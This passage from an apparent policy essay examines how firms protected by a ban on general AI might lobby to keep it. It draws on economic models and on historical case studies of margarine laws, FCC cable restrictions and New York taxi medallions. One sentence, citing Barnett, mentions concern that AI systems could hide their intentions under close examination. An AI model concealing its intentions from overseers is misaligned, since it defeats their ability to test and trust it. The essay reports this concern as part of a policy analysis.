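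All this comes from one set of assumed values in a preliminary paper. The later published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), instead found a long cycle in which established innovators had enough political influence to get new technologies prohibited, and innovation resumed only as they left the economy. In that model, a ban on general AI would last roughly as long as the careers of people who had built their skills around AI tools.

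A tool-only regime might create many such careers because it requires human direction. Hospitals would train staff to check what a program finds in a scan, and general AI could make that training worthless. But young people might not vote as they do in the model, where they support new technology because they can learn to run it. If general AI simply did their jobs, they might side with their elders, and the ban would be even harder to lift. Krusell and Rios-Rull also assume that governments can't compensate the losers, and they accept that allowing compensation might fundamentally change their results. A law that shared the profits of general AI widely could turn some of the ban's supporters against it.

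### Early entrants and later technologies

In the models described so far, the beneficiaries of a ban become more motivated to defend it over time. They may also become more powerful. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn how to regulate AI, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. Waiting is therefore risky, but so is acting early, because people discover many of a technology's effects only by using it. An industry's power depends on its money, how many voters it and its suppliers employ, where those voters live, and how much the public sympathises with it.

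Callander, a political economist at Stanford University, expects early AI companies to use this power against later competitors as well as against regulators. If a newcomer has a better technical approach, established firms can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers who foresee this will copy the established approach, and nobody will explore the alternatives.

Today the early entrants include the frontier labs, so Callander's argument could also imply rules that entrench large general models. A ban would give tool firms several years to become the established industry. If a start-up then designed a general AI that overseers could reliably control, tool firms could lobby for a standard requiring a person to approve every action. The start-up's system would fail that standard however safe it was. Investors who expected this would fund another X-ray program instead, and researchers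 might never produce the evidence that would justify ending the ban.

Callander offers no data or formal model for this. The early entrants he describes also can't always win, because their power depends partly on public sympathy, which they could lose if patients in other countries were visibly benefiting from general AI.

### Where the models fail

Coate and Morris's result holds only if investment is sunk. If changing businesses cost nothing, the company would pay up to 30 for a ban and the policymaker would ask for 60/γ, whichever business the company was in. The company would then get a ban whenever γ was above 2, regardless of the earlier policy. With a switching cost of 5, the earlier policy matters only when γ is between about 1.6 and 2.6. A company therefore has less reason to defend a ban if it has invested in general-purpose computers and programmers who can work on almost anything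 than if it has invested in a sales force that knows only hospitals, or in years of work to certify one product.

The effect also shrinks if a tool firm can easily start selling general AI. Suppose the X-ray company could switch after repeal at a cost of 5 and then earn 95 a period. It would make 90 without the ban and 100 with it, so it would pay at most 10 to keep the ban. The policymaker would ask for 80/γ, and the ban would survive only if γ were above 8.

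Organised opponents are a more serious problem for the theory. Coate and Morris assume that only the company lobbies, and say their result depends critically on this. If the public could organise, it would pay up to 90 for repeal, while the company would pay only up to 50 to keep the ban, so repeal would win. Frontier labs could lobby in the public's place, though they might be less able to after a long ban if they had dismissed the staff who built general AI.

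Tool firms also face the free-rider problem. Suppose five firms would each pay up to 10 to keep the ban, and the policymaker needs 40. They can keep it if each gives 8. But if each expects the others to give nothing, none has a reason to give, since 10 alone is not enough. Coate and Morris find that both outcomes are possible, so a ban can lapse even when its beneficiaries would have paid to keep it.

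Coate and Morris assume that voters do not respond to the ban by electing someone less willing to trade public wealth for private gain. They also consider a policymaker who can give the company cash but won't let the public's total cost rise above a limit. If cash is a cheaper way to enrich the company than the ban, she may give it cash and drop the ban, which is close to the deal Wittman expects.

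### What would weaken the effect

Legislators could make licences non-transferable, so that nobody would buy one and then need the ban to recover the price. The law would also have to cancel a licence when the company holding it was sold, or buyers would purchase the whole company to get the licence. Licence holders would still make other investments.

Taxing the rent would make the ban less valuable to firms. If the government took 15 of the tool company's 100 in profit under the ban, the most the company would pay to keep the ban would fall from 50 to 35. A company that serviced machines would enter the tool business only if γ were above 4, compared with 1 before the tax. The firms would presumably lobby against the tax too, and the finance ministry might come to rely on the revenue and want the ban to last.

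A fixed end date could prevent the investment. A machine-servicing company certain that the ban would end after one period would earn 80 and then 50 by moving into tools, 10 less in total than by continuing to service machines. But a date would not deter firms that expected to get it postponed, and if it did deter firms, hospitals could have fewer useful tools until the ban ended.

End dates help less once people have bought licences. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, doubts that phasing out taxi licences would work, because few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. Existing owners might lose heavily while the number of taxis barely rose. Dublin instead gave new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers and so recover part of their losses. A government could similarly give tool firms some of the first permits for general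 AI, though Kay thinks the Dublin method only moderates the problem.

Callander would rather keep firms from turning market success into political power. He suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, though he warns that firms might capture the agency. He also suggests that the richest parts of the industry be kept in separate companies from the parts that employ many people and have public sympathy. Under a tool-only regime, this could mean stopping a wealthy software company from buying the medical firms whose patients would be the most persuasive witnesses for the ban.

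### A long ban without a lobby

Barnett (2023) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments would extend even a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many researchers worry about systems that hide their intentions even under close examination, and it is hard to design a test that rules this out. A long pause could also make restarting more frightening, because computing power would keep getting cheaper and AI could improve very suddenly once developers were free to use it. A government that foresaw this might prefer to extend the pause.

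Barnett's example was Germany, which suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made the suspension part of a plan to close all its reactors. He also pointed to the United States, where companies may legally build nuclear plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. He personally estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He opposed an indefinite pause and expected falling costs to make one very hard to enforce without a worldwide police state.

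Barnett's explanation and Coate and Morris's could both be true, but they imply different patterns. If bans last because of sunk investment, they should last longest in countries where firms have spent the most on AI tools. If fear and the lack of proof are enough to sustain a ban, a country with almost no tool industry should be just as slow to lift its own.

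## Case study: the dairy industry against margarine

American and Canadian dairy farmers spent most of a century defending rules that restricted margarine, a cheaper substitute for butter. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès developed margarine from beef fat and milk in the late 1860s. It reached the United States in the 1870s, and within about a decade 37 companies there were making it, according to National Geographic. The farmers' complaints about fraud and health were partly true, and the farmers also stood to lose a lot of money. Laws, court cases and votes show what the farmers did as their public arguments grew weaker.

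### From labels to taxes

The first laws, passed by New York and Pennsylvania in 1877, only tried to stop shops from selling margarine as butter. Eastburn Reeder, a Pennsylvania butter maker of the time, thought margarine companies had a legitimate business and could charge whatever their product was worth, as long as they didn't use butter's name (quoted in Dewees, 1939, *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the US Department of Agriculture). But the early laws provided too few officials to enforce them, and by 1886 seven states had tried to ban margarine completely.

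Congress passed the Oleomargarine Act in August 1886. The statute, *An act defining butter*, taxed American margarine at 2 cents a pound and imported margarine at 15 cents. Manufacturers also had to pay $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. In 1902 Congress changed the tax to a quarter of a cent a pound on white margarine and 10 cents a pound on margarine coloured to look like butter. An earlier text of the bill, in the Congressional Record (1901), stated that it did not permit any state to forbid white margarine sold honestly.

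State legislatures used many kinds of restriction, often adopting a new one after a court or the voters had rejected the last:

| Restriction | Where and when | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Seven states, 1884–85 | The US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's in 1888, but ruled in 1898 that states could not keep out margarine shipped from other states in its original packages |
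| Pink colouring | New Hampshire, Minnesota, West Virginia and others, from 1885 | The Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that it amounted to a ban |
| No yellow colouring | New Jersey in 1886, more than 30 states by 1902 | Many states kept it until the 1950s |
| No milk in margarine | Washington and Oregon in 1923, Wisconsin in 1925 | Voters rejected the first two, and Wisconsin's courts struck down the third |
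| High licence fees for shops | Wisconsin, 1931 | A court blocked them |
| State tax on each pound | Half the states by 1935, many exempting American oils | The Supreme Court upheld Washington's 15-cent tax in 1934 |

Wisconsin tried almost everything on this list. In 1927 its supreme court ruled that the legislature could no more ban margarine to help dairy farmers than ban sheep to help cattle farmers (Crow 1933, *Legislative Control of Imitation Dairy Products in Wisconsin*). Legislators then set high licence fees. When a court blocked the fees for shops and restaurants, legislators lowered the fees and added a tax of 6 cents a pound, which they raised to 15 cents in 1935. The dairy industry ended up with stronger protection than before, despite losing several times in court.

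### Which complaints were true

Shops passed margarine off as butter in the late 1800s. Wisconsin's legislature tried a label law, a complete ban and two laws against deceptive sales before it regulated margarine's colour in 1895. Crow records that the second deceptive-sales law produced no convictions, and that restaurants kept serving margarine to guests who thought it was butter. Inspectors found it hard to prove that a grocer meant to deceive someone, but they could see whether his margarine was yellow. The best public-interest explanation of the colour rules is that legislators, after fourteen years of failure, chose something that officials could enforce by looking.

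The health complaints were mostly weaker. In 1885 the president of the Wisconsin Dairymen's Association repeated a newspaper story that margarine makers used deodorised fat from hogs that had died of cholera. In 1888 the US Supreme Court accepted Pennsylvania's finding that margarine was unhealthy, without examining the evidence for it. Ten years later the same court treated margarine as a nutritious food.

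The 1886 Act dealt with unhealthy margarine separately from the tax, by letting tax officials seize any that contained harmful ingredients. A company could appeal to a board that included the Surgeons-General of the Army and the Navy. A company whose margarine passed every test still owed 2 cents a pound, so concern for health can't explain the tax.

The colour rules also did more than prevent fraud. The Act defined butter as a product made from milk or cream "with or without additional coloring matter", so a dairy could dye pale butter yellow while a margarine company paid heavily to do the same. Yellow margarine owed 40 times as much tax as white margarine, even when it was clearly labelled. The pink laws went furthest. Nobody would have mistaken pink margarine for butter, but few people would eat it, and the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* reports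 that the state's pink law effectively ended margarine sales there in the 1890s.

The federal colour tax rewarded fraud. A dealer could buy white margarine taxed at a quarter of a cent, dye it and sell it as butter. In 1911 the Bureau of Internal Revenue reported almost 2,000 violations in a year. It blamed the two rates for "the corruption of great numbers of American citizens" and asked for a single rate. Congress kept both rates and in 1931 extended the higher one to margarine that was yellow only because of its oils, which settled a long dispute over what counted as artificial colour.

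By then little was left of the original case against margarine. The Wisconsin court had found in 1927 that margarine was wholesome and that buyers in the state knew what they were getting. According to Dewees, supporters of the new state taxes openly admitted that they wanted to protect the dairy industry. The taxes of the 1930s come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because courts had tested the public reasons for restricting margarine and the industry's purpose was on record. The label laws don't meet the standard, and the early colour rules are a mixed case.

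The fraud argument sometimes succeeded even against honestly labeled products. Wisconsin banned filled milk, which is skimmed milk with added vegetable fat, in 1921, and its supreme court upheld the ban because sellers could easily pass the product off as ordinary milk. Congress passed its own law against filled milk in 1923, and the US Supreme Court upheld it. *The True Story of Carolene Products* (Miller 1997) calls that decision an injustice. A court later declared the federal law unconstitutional.

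### How thousands of farms organised

Dairy farmers were numerous enough for free riding to be a serious problem, but many states already had dairy associations, which made organizing easier. According to FEE, a libertarian foundation, farmers formed a national association in 1882 to fight the adulteration of butter, and a committee of farmers petitioned New York for its margarine ban in 1884. FEE adds that the industry lobbied for state inspectors, who would come from the dairy associations.

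The campaign thus gained officials on public salaries. Wisconsin's first dairy and food commissioner, H. C. Thom, warned in 1890 that margarine would enter every dining room "with a deceitful bow and brazen smile". He doubted that the state should ban a harmless product, but he wanted manufacturers to make it look different from butter. Staff at a licensing office for AI tools could similarly become sincere defenders of the ban that created their jobs.

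Farmers also had public sympathy. Families made much of the country's butter at home, whereas margarine came from meatpacking companies with a reputation for ruthlessness. Many farmers could vote, unlike many of margarine's customers. One Canadian member of Parliament said in 1886 that the ban would have had less support if margarine's users had been the voters, according to the blog Glimpses of Canadian History, which draws on Ruth Dupré's work. Dupré's *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (1999) uses the interest-group theory of government to examine why both countries treated margarine so harshly.

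### Prices and sales

The early state rules cut production sharply and left margarine less than 2 cents a pound cheaper than butter, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. AIER puts dairy products at 7% to 13% of spending in the poorest households. The price gap was wider by 1916, when good margarine cost 26 cents a pound in Minneapolis and St. Paul and good butter cost 40 cents. Adding 10 cents of tax for yellow margarine would have removed most of that difference.

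Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a packet of dye, which families could legally mix in at home. A man who did this as a boy in Wisconsin told WPR, in *I can't believe it's not yellow*, that it took about ten minutes a pound and made "a god-awful mess". The rule may have served some purpose, since a family that dyed its own margarine knew it wasn't butter, but they could have learned that from a clear label.

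Dewees provides the best evidence on the state taxes. She compared the number of shops with a federal licence to sell white margarine in 1927–28, before the taxes, with the number in 1936–37:

| State tax on white margarine | Change in licensed shops |
|---|---|
| 15 cents a pound on all of it (Washington and Wisconsin) | From 8,993 to 14 |
| 10 cents a pound on all of it | Down 91% |
| 5 cents a pound on all of it | Down about half |
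| None | Up 11% |

The Great Depression can't explain most of the decline, because it also hit the states without a tax. But the figures probably overstate the fall in consumption. The number of licensed shops in Oklahoma fell by 90%, even though the state's tax commission had no money to buy tax stamps and said that people generally ignored the law. Some shops presumably kept selling margarine without a licence.

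### Canada suspended its ban and then restored it

Canada was stricter than the United States. According to the publisher's summary of Heick's *A Propensity to Protect*, it banned making, importing and selling margarine in 1886, at the urging of the dairy industry and on the premise that margarine was impure. The government lifted the ban in 1917 because the war had made butter scarce, but it allowed margarine for only one year at a time, and the ban returned in 1923.

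That March, E. T. Love, the secretary of the Alberta Dairymen's Association, published a brochure urging the government to restore the ban. In *Oleomargarine and its Relation to Canadian Economics* (1923), he complained that 41.2% of the margarine sold since 1917 had come from the United States. He also claimed that manufacturers used secret recipes and poor fats, and cited a book by the nutrition scientist E. V. McCollum. McCollum had helped to discover vitamin A in butter, and margarine made from vegetable oil lacked it, so this part of the health case had some substance. Manufacturers could solve the problem by adding the vitamin, and later did. Love's brochure used a commercial complaint, a doubtful accusation and a real scientific finding to support one demand, and a reader would have had trouble telling which mattered most to him.

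Margarine had not done the dairy industry obvious harm. Sinclair (1948) told the House of Commons, in *Dairy Industry Act*, that butter production and consumption rose every year while margarine was legal. He was attacking the ban, and butter sales might have grown faster without margarine, but the industry doesn't seem to have been close to collapse.

In Coate and Morris's model, suspending a policy can end it for good only if the firms it protected move into another business. Canada's dairies had no reason to move. Margarine companies had little reason to build factories when their permission might expire within the year, and imports supplied much of the market. The suspension therefore left the ban's supporters in place and created few opponents. The ban might have returned without any lobbying, since the government had lifted it only as a war measure. But the war ended in 1918, and the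 ban did not return until years after the shortage.

By 1948 the ban was under pressure from outside Canada. A trade agreement signed in Geneva committed Canada to remove its import ban, and Newfoundland, where margarine cost about half as much as butter, wanted to keep making margarine if it joined Canada. Officials agreed to this as long as none was shipped to another province. They also noted that tariffs could be high enough to "leave the dairy industry completely undisturbed". Sinclair called such a tariff hypocrisy.

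On 14 December 1948 the Supreme Court of Canada legalised making and selling margarine but kept the import ban, as The Press reported in *Making and Selling Margarine* (1948). The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Validity of Section 5 (a) Dairy Industry Act* (1949) depended on which powers belonged to the federal government, so nobody had to prove that margarine was safe or that the ban no longer served its purpose. Some provinces then adopted rules on margarine's colour, and Quebec kept its rule until 2008.

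### Who ended the laws

American dairy farmers lost the support of other farmers, who had been their strongest allies. In 1933 margarine manufacturers got 75% of their fats from imported coconut oil and only 9% from cottonseed oil. Many southern states then taxed margarine that contained foreign oil and exempted margarine made from American crops. By 1935 cottonseed oil's share had risen to 32%, and by 1937 American vegetable oils supplied almost 65% of the fat. The taxes protected cotton growers from coconut oil, but also gave them a reason to want people to eat more margarine.

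Soybean growers came to share this interest. The Farm Bureau in Minnesota, which represented both dairy and soybean farmers, eventually supported legalising yellow margarine. One of its delegates pointed out in 1962 that people were already driving to Iowa to buy it, according to The Columbian's *Why Minn. once required margarine to be pink*. The margarine manufacturers' association had also become strong enough by 1950 to compete with the dairy groups, according to The Society Pages.

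Consumers mattered too, especially when a state let them vote directly on a law. Voters rejected margarine taxes in California in 1926 and 1936 and in Oregon in 1932 and 1933, but Oklahoma's voters kept their tax by 342,993 votes to 265,890. Many people tried margarine during the Depression and the Second World War because butter was expensive or scarce, and some found they didn't mind it. Canadian soldiers got used to it in Britain, but according to the Canadian Book Review Annual's review of *A Propensity to Protect*, Heick thinks the growth of cities did more to defeat the Canadian dairy lobby, because city voters cared little about dairy farmers.

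As support weakened, a national federation of milk cooperatives tried to save the rule the dairy industry valued most by proposing in 1949 to end the federal tax but ban yellow margarine. Congress repealed the tax in 1950. According to American Heritage's *Time Machine*, thirteen of the fifteen states that still prohibited yellow margarine had dropped their bans by 1955. In 1957 Americans ate more margarine than butter for the first time. Minnesota legalised yellow margarine in 1963 and Wisconsin in 1967. Minnesota and North Dakota taxed margarine until 1 July 1975.

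Wisconsin still forbids state institutions from serving students, patients or prisoners margarine in place of table butter, with some medical exceptions. Breaking the state's margarine rules can bring a fine of up to $500 and three months in jail. In 2025 some dairy farmers complained at a Farm Bureau meeting about margarine in schools, and two legislators who had grown up on farms proposed extending the rule to all schools. *Pass the butter* (Pulley, 2025) reports that one of them said he expected little opposition. The State Assembly passed the bill in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's page on *AB 664* (2025), but PRIA's *WI AB664* (2025) lists it as failed.

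### What carries over to AI

If a court struck down a ban on general AI or voters tired of it, tool firms could ask instead for a licence fee, a tax or a rule about some visible feature of the product. To judge whether the ban had ended, an observer would need to check for all of these. Suspending the ban one year at a time might change very little, because developers would hesitate to invest while tool firms waited for the ban to return.

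Companies that sell AI tools would have fewer votes than dairy farmers did, and probably less sympathy. Their opponents, the frontier labs, are also much larger relative to them than the margarine companies were relative to the dairy industry.

The biggest difference between margarine and general AI is that margarine threatened no catastrophe. If legislators had legalised it too early, dishonest grocers would have cheated some customers, and legislators could have banned it again. Releasing an uncontrollable general AI might be irreversible, so a legislature could reasonably keep general AI banned for much longer than it would margarine.

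## Case study: broadcasters against cable television

Legislatures wrote most of the margarine laws, but an expert agency wrote the rules that held back cable television. A tool-only regime would probably depend on an agency too. From 1962 to 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, limited what cable companies could show. It wanted to protect free local television as a public service, and its case did not rest on any physical danger from cable.

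### What early cable did

Mountains kept Philadelphia's television signals from reaching Lansford, Pennsylvania, 65 miles away. In about 1950 Robert Tarlton, a radio salesman in Lansford, and some friends put up a tall antenna in the mountains and ran cables from it to people's homes. Customers paid $125 for installation and $3 a month to watch three Philadelphia stations, according to EBSCO. About seventy such systems existed by 1952.

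According to *Cable Television, Regulation of*, broadcasters liked cable at first, presumably because it brought them viewers they couldn't otherwise reach. They changed their minds when cable companies began using microwave relays to import stations from distant cities, even into places that already had stations. Local stations made money by selling an audience to advertisers, and each imported station took some of that audience away. Cable companies also paid nothing for the programs they imported, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1968 and 1974 that copyright law didn't require them to.

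The FCC worried most about stations on ultra high frequencies (UHF). Most viewers got a worse picture from them than from stations on very high frequencies (VHF), and many UHF stations were short of money. The FCC had encouraged them because it wanted more local and varied programs.

### What the FCC prohibited

At first the FCC refused to regulate cable, saying it had no authority. *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling on the eventual repeal, traces most of the steps that followed.

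| Year | What the FCC did | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Refused the Carter Mountain company a permit for microwave relays to a cable system, because a local station would lose money | The local station |
| 1965 | Made cable systems carry local stations, and for 30 days not duplicate their programs | Station owners, who had asked for stricter limits |
| 1966 | Barred new distant signals in the 100 largest markets unless a cable company showed at a hearing that they would serve the public and not harm UHF stations | Broadcasters, and the FCC out of concern for UHF |
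| 1968 | Suspended the hearings and proposed that cable companies get the distant station's consent | The FCC itself |
| 1970 and 1975 | Restricted the films and sport that cable companies could charge extra for | Broadcasters |
| 1972 | Allowed a few distant signals, but let local stations have some programs blacked out | The White House, the FCC's chairman and the industries concerned |

In early 1965 an association of about 150 big-market stations formally asked the FCC to limit how far cable systems could carry television signals. The FCC's action that April alarmed at least one congressman, who introduced a bill because he thought Congress urgently needed to consider the matter. The trade magazine TV&C (1965) printed his speech.

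The 1966 order mattered more because 86% of American households with a television lived in the 100 largest markets. The 1968 proposal made things worse for cable companies because almost every request for consent failed. People in the industry called the period that followed "the freeze".

The 1972 rules ended the freeze. In the 50 largest markets, a cable company could offer three network stations and three independent ones, including local stations. The limit on independents fell to two in the next 50 markets and one in smaller places. Where local stations already filled the quota in a major market, the company could still add two distant independents. But if a local station in the 50 largest markets had bought exclusive rights to a program, it could make the cable company black out that program on imported channels, even if the station never planned to show it.

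Commissioner Nicholas Johnson accused the broadcasters of forcing a "sweetheart deal" on the FCC. FCC chairman Dean Burch called this nonsense in a statement attached to the *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972). He wrote that copyright owners had accepted the agreement most willingly, followed by cable companies, with broadcasters "a very distant third". Burch was defending a bargain he had helped to arrange, but he acknowledged that the negotiations had added the blackout rule, which the FCC had only promised to study six months earlier. Broadcasters got something valuable from the deal, even if they had wanted much more.

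The FCC limited films and sport because of a different fear, which it called siphoning. Cable companies that charged extra for a film might outbid free stations for it. One commissioner suggested that subscribers would pay 15 to 30 cents an hour for a recent film, while advertisers would pay only 3 cents a viewer. A million subscribers could then outbid advertisers trying to reach five to ten million free viewers. In 1969 the FCC had decided against such limits because it had no evidence that cable was big enough to outbid free stations, but it reversed itself nine months later. The 1975 version of the limits prohibited cable companies from charging separately for films between three and ten years old, or for events such as the World Series if free television had shown them in the previous five years. Pay channels could carry no advertising and could fill no more than 90% of their hours with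 films and sport.

### Would cable have destroyed free television?

The public-interest argument was about people who didn't subscribe. Many rural households couldn't get cable, and others couldn't afford it. If enough of their neighbours watched imported stations, the local station might cut its programs or close, and people without cable would lose that service. Burch also doubted that the FCC could let cable grow freely and restrain it later, an approach he called "a prescription for regulatory disaster".

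Economists had begun testing the argument by 1966, when Fisher, Ferrall and colleagues studied how cable affected stations' audiences and how audiences affected their revenue in *Community Antenna Television Systems and Local Television Station Audience*. By 1972 the FCC had received studies that predicted anything from severe harm to substantial help. The studies disagreed partly because audience-measurement companies didn't record cable households separately, so there was almost no direct evidence of what those households watched.

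Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, were mostly optimistic about cable. Leland Johnson (1970), in *The Future of Cable Television*, recommended letting cable companies import any station if they paid for the programs. Rolla Edward Park (1971), in *Cable Television and UHF Broadcasting*, expected cable to help independent UHF stations modestly through the 1970s. Cable subscribers saw UHF stations as clearly as VHF ones, which could make up for some of the viewers lost to imported channels. Some economists doubted that the evidence justified deregulation. Besen and Mitchell (1973), in *Economic Analysis and Television Regulation*, reviewed a well-known book by Roger Noll and two colleagues and concluded that its main policy judgments went further than the research could support.

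The studies had only a limited effect on the 1972 rules. *The Role of Analysis in Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Park, 1972) collected accounts from economists, FCC staff and both industries. All agreed that the two sides had used economic analysis mainly as a weapon. The commissioners never studied the reports, although the reports did calm some of the more extreme fears.

Later in the decade, *Audience Diversion Due to Cable Television* (Park, 1979) used better data, with separate figures for cable and non-cable viewing in 121 counties. A shorter paper with the same main title, Park (1980), explains the method. Each type of station gets a score for how strongly it attracts viewers, and households divide their viewing in proportion to the scores. A local VHF network station scores 1 and an imported independent scores 0.4.

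Suppose a town has three local VHF network stations and its cable company imports four independents. The seven stations' scores add up to 4.6, of which the local stations account for 3, so cable households give the local stations 65% of their viewing. The local stations lose 7% of their total audience if a fifth of households subscribe, and 21% if three-fifths do.

Park's own estimates for markets with three network stations were similar. Local stations would lose 2% of their audience under the existing rules, 7% soon after the FCC relaxed them, and up to 20% if many more households subscribed. In smaller markets, stations could lose 22% even in the near term under the most relaxed rules. Park thought this estimate was too high, because many viewers there already picked up stations from neighbouring markets with an ordinary antenna. But he left out new services such as pay television, which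 could have made the losses larger. His results broadly agreed with five other studies, including one filed by the National Association of Broadcasters.

A station could probably survive a 7% loss of audience. A 20% loss would be serious for a weak station, so the broadcasters' fears had some basis. But the estimates barely supported the prediction that imported signals would destroy free television.

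There was much less evidence for siphoning. In *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, could find only some mathematical exercises and two facts in the record. The facts were that championship boxing matches often appeared only on closed-circuit television in theatres, and that the stuntman Evel Knievel's attempt to jump the Snake River canyon had too.

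### How the rules ended

In 1976 Congress removed one reason for the restrictions by passing a copyright law that let cable companies retransmit programs without permission if they paid a set fee. Until then, the limits on distant signals had partly made up for the missing copyright payments. The FCC began reviewing the blackout rule that year, and in 1977 it began reviewing the whole economic relationship between cable and broadcasting.

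Home Box Office, which sold films to cable subscribers, had meanwhile challenged the limits on pay channels. In March 1977 the D.C. Circuit struck down the limits for cable, ruling that the FCC had exceeded its authority, lacked evidence of a problem and violated the right to free speech. The film rule was also far too broad, because it restricted films that free television would never have shown. A loose definition in an AI bill could similarly prohibit harmless products.

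Technology was also making the rules less useful to broadcasters. Newer cable systems had 35 or more channels, and satellites could supply them with films, news, sport and religious programs that no local station carried. Limits on imported broadcast stations did not stop these satellite channels from taking viewers.

In 1979 the FCC's staff recommended repeal in two reports, estimating that unregulated cable would take less than 10% of local stations' audiences and reduce the industry's revenue only slightly. The staff could check this against experience, because the 1972 rules had exempted signals that cable systems already carried. Independent stations had prospered in markets with these exemptions. The FCC also examined the stations that said cable had harmed them and found that it had hurt none of them. When broadcasters criticised Park's methods, the FCC had him redo the analysis to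 address their objections, and his results didn't change.

The FCC voted for repeal in 1980, with three commissioners dissenting at least in part. Cable companies' trade associations supported the decision. ABC, NBC, the National Association of Broadcasters and four professional sports leagues joined a court case to restore the rules. As a fallback, broadcasters also argued for a Commerce Department proposal to require cable companies to get a station's consent before retransmitting its programs. A similar requirement had produced the freeze in 1968. The Second Circuit suspended the repeal in November 1980 but upheld it on 16 June 1981. Cable companies still had to carry local stations until another court struck down that requirement in 1985.

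An agency enforcing a ban on general AI would have more trouble getting this kind of evidence. The FCC could compare towns with different cable service, but letting a few towns or companies use general AI as a test might be too dangerous.

### Lobbying, belief and Congress

The FCC probably began restricting cable because of its own beliefs. It had promoted local and UHF stations for years, and it had declined to regulate cable in the 1950s. Its caution in 1972 was also reasonable given how little anyone knew about cable households. The FCC later ordered new studies and repealed the rules over broadcasters' objections, which commissioners who only wanted to please broadcasters would have had no reason to do.

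Concern for weak stations explains the details of the rules less well. Johnson found that the policy protected the profits of strong VHF stations in the largest cities, although the FCC could have written rules to protect only the most vulnerable ones. Lobbying explains the details better, particularly the limits on films and sport. Between October 1974 and March 1975, after public arguments had closed, broadcasters met FCC officials privately about 18 times and cable companies about nine times. Film and sports interests had five meetings each, and public-interest groups had none. According to FCC staff, broadcasters used some of the discussions to describe rules they "could live with". The D.C. Circuit said it couldn't tell how much these meetings had changed the rules, but it suspected the industries had settled the rules by compromise. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, this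 is the most suspicious episode in the history of the cable rules.

Congress contributed mainly by not acting. Burch complained that broadcasters, cable companies and copyright owners could each block any copyright bill they disliked. Some of this delay was therefore the result of lobbying. In 1972 Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the FCC should have wide latitude until Congress acted, according to a U.S. Supreme Court opinion about another cable rule. Members of Congress may also have intervened directly. Henry Geller, a lawyer who took part in the pay-cable proceeding, alleged that the FCC was ready to relax the film limits in 1974 until ABC persuaded key members to press it not to.

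The broadcasters thus had more success shaping the rules than keeping them in place. Their opposition may also have softened by the end, since several broadcasting groups had invested heavily in cable by the time *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation* was published (Krasnow, 1982). Companies that sell AI tools might likewise win favourable exceptions from an agency that sincerely feared general AI, but still lose the ban if the agency's own tests showed the fear was no longer justified.

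### How long the rules delayed cable

Some restriction on distant signals was in force for about 19 years, from the Carter Mountain decision in 1962 to the court ruling in 1981. In the 100 largest markets, the FCC kept out nearly all new distant signals for six years, from 1966 to 1972, and limited them for nine more. The strictest limits on pay channels lasted about seven years.

Cable itself lost less time than that, because it would have grown slowly anyway in big cities, where people already had several channels and a good picture. Studies that the FCC reviewed found that importing four independent stations raised the share of households subscribing by at least 9 percentage points, which helped but was often not enough. Park (1971), in *Prospects for Cable in the 100 Largest Television Markets*, thought relaxing the limits on distant signals wouldn't make cable profitable in most of these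 markets unless companies also offered new services. Films and sport were the obvious candidates, and the FCC restricted both until 1977.

If big-city cable could have become profitable as soon as the 1966 order, the rules delayed it by about eleven years, until the limits on pay channels fell. If it couldn't have become profitable until the larger systems of the early 1970s, the delay was closer to five years. Subscription figures don't show which estimate is right. Cable served 9% of viewers in 1971, according to *Federal and State Regulation of Cable Television*, and 19% of households by 1979, while most of the rules were still in force. It reached more than half of households about a decade later, according to Hazlett's *CATV*, but by then satellites had given people many more reasons to subscribe.

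## Case study: taxi owners against ride-hailing

New York City still limits the number of its taxis, but the permits have lost about nine-tenths of their value since 2014, largely because of ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, which let people order a car through a phone app. These companies entered under a different kind of licence, which at the time had no limit on numbers. They could therefore compete with taxis while the taxi limit stayed in place, whereas cable companies could not compete freely until the FCC repealed its rules.

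### What a medallion was worth

A New York taxi needs a medallion, a licence that its owner can lease out or sell. In 1937 the city decided that too many taxis were crowding the streets and depressing drivers' earnings. It let existing operators keep their licences and limited the total to 13,595, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel that included officials, drivers and lenders. The number fell to 11,787 as some owners let their licences lapse, and the city auctioned no new ones until 1996.

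| Date | Price of one medallion |
|---|---|
| Soon after the Second World War | $2,500 on average |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| September 1997 | Up to $285,555 |
| May 2008 | Up to $656,000 |
| March 2014 | Up to $1,210,250 |
| January 2018 | $188,796 on average |
| November 2019 | $164,518 on average |
| October 2025 | About $115,000 |

The last figure comes from AutoMarketplace's *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025), and the others from the task force.

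Taxi medallions illustrate Tullock's transitional gains trap. If a medallion brings in $80,000 a year after the driver's wages and the cost of the car, investors who want an 8% return will pay $1 million for it. A driver who borrows the full price at 8% pays the $80,000 to the lender in interest each year and keeps only ordinary wages. If competition then cuts the medallion's annual income to $16,000, its value falls to $200,000, but the driver still owes $1 million.

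The price can also fall before the profit does. If investors come to expect a 12% chance each year that the protection will end, they will want a 20% annual return instead of 8% and will pay only $400,000. Shares in tool firms would behave similarly under a ban on general AI. A sharp drop on news of a possible repeal would roughly show how much of their value depended on the ban.

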